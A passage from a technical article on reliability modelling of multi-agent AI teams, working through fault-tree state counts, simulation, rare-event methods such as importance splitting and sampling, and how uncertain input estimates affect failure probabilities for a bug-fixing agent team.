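To keep the arithmetic short, this version of the team's tree leaves out the switch that moves the workers to the fallback service. The remaining parts have the following states:

- **Shared cause D:** present or absent.
- **Each of the three workers:** clean, corrupted or failed. A failed worker has built a latent error into its patch and will submit a wrong fix.
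- **Model service:** running on the main service, running on the fallback, or lost.
- **Reviewer:** right or wrong.

If the solver tracks everything in one chain, there are 2 × 3³ × 3 × 2 = 324 states. Counting the workers in each state instead of naming them reduces their 27 combinations to ten, which leaves 120. Conditioning on D then separates the workers from each other, and the service and the reviewer were already separate. No remaining module has more than three states, so the analyst can solve the tree by hand:

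1. **One worker.** The chain with clean, corrupted and failed contexts gives each worker an 8.6% chance of failing within 50 steps (0.0855 before rounding).
2. **The vote.** The vote fails 2.1% of the time if the workers are independent. With a beta factor of 0.5, D makes all three workers fail in 4.3% of tasks, and the vote's total failure probability rises to 4.8%.
3. **The reviewer.** A reviewer that wrongly overrules the majority in 1% of tasks raises the team's failure probability to 3.0% with independent workers and 5.8% with the shared cause.
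4. **The model service.** The spare system solved by hand at the start, with a failure rate of 0.01 per hour and a one-hour run, adds about 0.005 percentage points.

The last figure treats the fallback as a cold spare. A hot spare would add about 0.01 percentage points, and using the earlier estimate of 0.05% for overlapping outages would still give a total of 5.8%. The service, the only part of this tree with a dynamic gate, contributes less than a thousandth of the total. With these numbers, a static tree with the same 8.6% for each worker would also give 5.8%. The shared cause nearly doubles the total, and a static tree can represent it just as well.

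### Changing the team

Small changes to the team can make the tree much harder to solve. The table gives the number of states for the whole team, including D, the service and the reviewer.

| Team | States in one chain | States after symmetry | Largest module after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three workers | 324 | 120 | 3 |
| Three workers with a common notebook | 324 | 120 | 10 |
| 50 identical workers with a common notebook | about 9 × 10²⁴ | 15,912 | 1,326 |
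| 50 different workers without a notebook | about 9 × 10²⁴ | about 9 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| 50 different workers with a common notebook | about 9 × 10²⁴ | about 9 × 10²⁴ | about 7 × 10²³ |

A shared notebook lets one worker's error spread to the others, so the workers are no longer independent given D. If the notebook contains an error exactly when at least one worker is corrupted or has failed, the workers' states determine the notebook's condition, and the team still has 120 states. If an error can stay in the notebook after every worker has corrected its own context, the model must track the notebook separately, which doubles the total to 240.

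A model with 50 identical workers is still easy to solve, but the extra workers don't make the team much safer. Without a notebook, a majority of the 50 almost never fail for separate reasons. But all 50 fail whenever D is present, so the vote fails 4.3% of the time, compared with 4.8% for three workers.

Fifty different workers without a notebook are also easy to solve, although the solver can't merge any of them. It solves a three-state chain for each worker, once with D and once without, and then adds the workers to the vote one at a time. It stores only the probability of each possible number of failures so far, at most 51 values.

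Adding a notebook to the 50 different workers rules out an exact solution, because the solver can neither separate the workers nor merge them. The analyst could get bounds by solving the team twice, once with every worker as reliable as the best one and once with every worker as reliable as the worst. Each version has 15,912 states. The bounds are valid only if one worker's mistake never makes another worker less likely to fail.

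The bounds can also be far apart. Suppose the three workers with a shared build cache make mistakes at rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 per step while the cache is clean, and at five times those rates once it contains a bad file. Three copies of the best worker would lose the vote 3.0% of the time over 50 steps, and three copies of the worst would lose it 18.5% of the time. With only three workers, the solver can also compute the exact answer, 9.3%. Bounds this wide might be enough to approve or reject a design, but they aren't enough to rank two similar ones.

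### Simulating the tree

Budde and Stoelinga (2020) describe plain simulation of a fault tree in *Automated Rare Event Simulation for Fault Tree Analysis via Minimal Cut Sets*. The program draws a random failure time for every basic event and moves the clock to the earliest one. If the failed component can be repaired, the program draws a repair time for it. It then moves to the next event and continues until the mission ends. The estimated probability of the top event is the share of simulated histories in which it occurred.

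Simulating an agent team needs only a small change, because time in the model advances in steps. At each step, the program draws at random whether each worker makes a mistake, corrects one or fails. With 50 workers and 50 steps, each history takes 2,500 draws. The program keeps only the current history in memory, so it doesn't have to store the 9 × 10²⁴ possible states.

The number of histories depends on how rare the failure is. To estimate a probability p with a relative error of at most 10%, at 95% confidence, the program needs about

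n = (1.96/0.1)² × (1 − p)/p, or roughly 384 × (1 − p)/p.

| Probability of failure | Histories needed |
|---|---|
| 5.8% (the whole team) | about 6,200 |
| 1% | about 38,000 |
| 0.1% | about 384,000 |
| 0.005% (the spare service alone) | about 7.7 million |

A simulation of 50 workers with 6,200 histories takes about 15 million draws, which a laptop can do in seconds. Halving the error takes four times as many histories.

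Simulation can also handle features that are difficult to solve exactly, such as repairs and lifetimes that aren't exponential. An analyst could even let an agent's failure rate depend on exactly which steps left errors in its context, which would need about 10¹⁵ states in a Markov chain. Estimating all those rates from logs would be the harder part.

Simulation needs a model in which chance decides everything, as *Analysis of non-Markovian repairable fault trees through rare event simulation* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2022) explains. If two computers need the same spare, or an agent may or may not run a check, the analyst has to assign a probability to each option before simulating. An exact solver can leave the choice open and return a range of results.

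### Rare failures

Plain simulation is enough for the bug-fixing team, which fails 5.8% of the time. A payment agent that should fail once in 100,000 runs needs a better method, because measuring that rate to within 10% would take about 38 million simulated histories. Rare-event simulation reduces this number by making failures more frequent and then correcting for the change. Its two main forms are importance splitting and importance sampling.

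Importance splitting copies histories that are getting close to failure. Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate it with a biased coin that lands on heads with probability 1/80. They want the probability of at least three heads in eight flips, which is about 1 in 9,600. When a history gets its first head, the program makes seven copies and continues each separately. When a copy gets a second head, the program makes five copies of it. A history that reaches three heads this way counts as 1/35 of a success, because 7 × 5 = 35 copies came from the same beginning.

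Splitting on a fault tree requires a measure of how close each history is to failure. Budde and Stoelinga use minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of basic events that together cause the top event. In the bug-fixing team, any two workers form a cut set, so a history with one failed worker is halfway to failure and worth copying. Because cut sets ignore the order of failures, Budde and Stoelinga exclude trees with priority-AND gates. Budde and colleagues also tested a measure that follows the structure of the tree gate by gate, and it usually gave better results than cut sets.

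The tests covered 27 repairable trees and gave each method the same computing time as plain simulation. In the best case, splitting produced a confidence interval about 100 times narrower. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulated histories, so plain simulation would need about 10,000 times as long to match that.

The gain depended heavily on the tree and the version of splitting. For estimating the probability of failure by a fixed time, a widely used version called RESTART was no better than plain simulation overall. Another version, Fixed Effort, produced the best result, but often found no failures in a model of high-voltage cabinets. At least six components had to fail in that model, and repairs were much faster than failures, so most simulated runs that approached failure returned to normal before reaching it.

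This could be a problem for agents, which may also repair errors quickly. In the clean-or-corrupted chain, a corrupted context has a 20% chance per step of becoming clean again and only a 5% chance of failing.

Importance sampling raises the failure rates themselves. For the cold spare with a failure rate of 0.01 per hour, the program could simulate both components with a rate of 1 per hour, so that about 26% of one-hour histories end in failure. It then gives each failed history a weight equal to its probability density under the true rates divided by its density under the raised rates. If the second component fails after s hours, the weight is

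(0.01/1)² × exp((1 − 0.01)s),

which is between 0.0001 and 0.00027. The sum of the weights divided by the number of histories gives the original 0.00005. About 1,150 histories are enough for a 10% error, compared with 7.7 million for plain simulation.

Choosing the new rates is harder in a large tree, because some failures matter only in combination with others. *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) uses cut sets to decide which failures to make more likely in each configuration of the system. In *Rare Event Simulation for Dynamic Fault Trees* (2017), Ruijters, Reijsbergen and colleagues applied importance sampling to trees with complex repairs and evaluated some that the existing exact methods and standard simulation could not handle.

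The program DFTRES automates this approach. On four repairable trees, Budde, Ruijters and Stoelinga found in *The Dynamic Fault Tree Rare Event Simulator* that its running time hardly depended on how small the failure probability was, even near 10⁻³⁰. The number of failures on the shortest path to a system failure mattered more. They also warn that the program's 95% confidence intervals can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time, so such a program is worth checking on a smaller version of the tree that an exact solver can handle.

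### Rerunning the agents

Simulating the tree costs almost nothing, but running the real agents takes time and money. If one run of the bug-fixing team costs $5 and takes 25 minutes, measuring a 5.8% failure rate to within 10% would take about 6,200 runs. Those runs would cost $31,000 and take 108 days if done one at a time. Measuring a 0.005% rate the same way would cost about $38 million.

Real runs need no tree, and they include the effects of whatever the workers share, even if nobody has identified it, as long as the test bugs resemble the bugs the team will face. But they only measure the team the company ran. If the company adds a worker or replaces the reviewer, it has to repeat the runs, whereas with a tree it only needs new figures for the part that changed.

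The tree's inputs also come from real runs. Estimating one worker's 8.6% failure probability to within 10% of its value takes about 4,100 worker runs, and the company still needs to know how often workers fail together. Measuring the vote's 4.8% failure probability directly to the same precision takes about 7,600 team runs, or 22,700 worker runs. The tree saves runs mainly by breaking a rare system failure into more frequent failures of the system's parts.

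Researchers are also adapting rare-event methods to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to splitting. It periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the rare failure, using the model's internal activity as a guide. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts splitting to work with the model's internal activity, because text can't be changed in small amounts.

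These methods estimate the probability of rare model outputs. Applying them to an agent would be harder, because copying a run halfway through means copying its files, databases and tool sessions as well as its context. A company could do this for a coding agent in a test environment, but not for an agent that has already sent an email.

### Exact answers from uncertain inputs

Suppose the company tests two workers on 200 past bugs. Each worker fails on 17, including nine that both fail on. These results are close to what the model predicts with an 8.6% failure rate and half of the failures shared, but they leave a lot of uncertainty.

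With 17 failures in 200 bugs, a worker's true failure rate could be from 5.4% to 13.2%, at 95% confidence. If half of its failures are shared, the team's failure probability is between roughly 4% and 9%. The shared fraction is also uncertain, because nine joint failures in 200 bugs are consistent with values from about 0.2 to 1. Even if each worker's failure rate were exactly 8.6%, that range alone would put the team's failure probability between 4.0% and 9.5%.

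A simulation with 6,200 histories would usually give an answer between 5.2% and 6.4%. If uncertainty in the inputs alone gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate, simulation error widens it only to about 2.6 points. The company would learn much more by testing another 200 bugs than by replacing the simulation with an exact solver.

An exact solution still helps when the company compares designs. Improving the reviewer's error rate from 1% to 0.5% would lower the team's failure probability from 5.8% to 5.3%. An exact solver computes that difference immediately, while a simulation needs about 36,000 histories of each design to detect it reliably. Uncertain inputs matter less here because both designs have the same workers, so an error in the workers' failure rate affects both results similarly.

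An exact solver also makes it easy to see how input uncertainty affects the answer. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that a two-out-of-three vote never becomes more reliable when one of its agents becomes less reliable, so solving the model at the low and high ends of the agents' reliability ranges bounds the result. Simulating the two ends would add random error to both bounds. For larger trees, the analyst can draw 1,000 sets of plausible inputs and solve the tree exactly for each. Simulating 6,200 histories per set instead would take 6.2 million histories. This is still quick for a small tree, but each of the 1,000 answers would include random error.

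Neither method can make up for missing data about dependence between failures. If the simulation draws the three workers' failures independently, it will estimate that the vote fails about 2.1% of the time, however many histories it runs. With a million histories, the 95% interval would be 2.04% to 2.10%, far from the 4.8% that applies when half the failures are shared. A narrow interval, like an exact solution, only means that the program has solved its model accurately.

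In practice, solving exactly where possible and simulating only the rest often takes the least computation. For the 50 different workers with a notebook, the analyst would simulate only the workers, once with D and once without, and solve the model service and the reviewer exactly. If D makes every worker fail, the simulation with D is unnecessary.

### How published models do it

Published models of agent reliability often combine an exact calculation with sampling. Tunctürk and colleagues modelled their three agents and the voter in a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and their conditional probabilities, and solved it exactly. They obtained the ranges for the agents' failure probabilities by drawing 1,200 random samples for each of 32 sets of prior assumptions.

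Those ranges came from the method in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It starts from several plausible prior beliefs instead of one and reports the range of results they lead to. It also weights each kind of task by how often users are expected to ask for it. The method assumes that the model starts every task in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that agent workflows with memory or tools break this assumption and need a fundamentally different approach. The method suits the chemical-hazard agents better than most, because each call reads one saved page and returns a list of codes.

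In the hazard-code study, uncertainty about the mix of tasks mattered less than uncertainty about the agents. When Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that exactly 20% of substances would have a single hazard code, the vote's range was 2.6 percentage points wide, all of it due to the agents. Letting that share vary from 5% to 35% widened the range to 3.8 points. They calculated that the probability of getting ten substances right in a row was between 53% and 70% for the vote and between 69% and 99.5% for GPT-5-mini alone.

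TraceToChain also solves its chain exactly and handles the uncertainty separately. It estimates a range for each transition probability from the counts, then checks the ranges by refitting the chain to random resamples of the logged runs. The endpoints of the two sets of ranges typically differed by about 0.01. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes using the chain to predict the effect of small design changes, such as adding a fallback search tool, without rerunning the benchmark.

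The hazard-code model and TraceToChain's chains are small enough to solve exactly, partly because neither combines gates with an order of failures. Tunctürk and colleagues describe other recent work that passes confidence scores through a Bayesian network of workflow stages, but the network represents each stage by a single value rather than separate failure modes.
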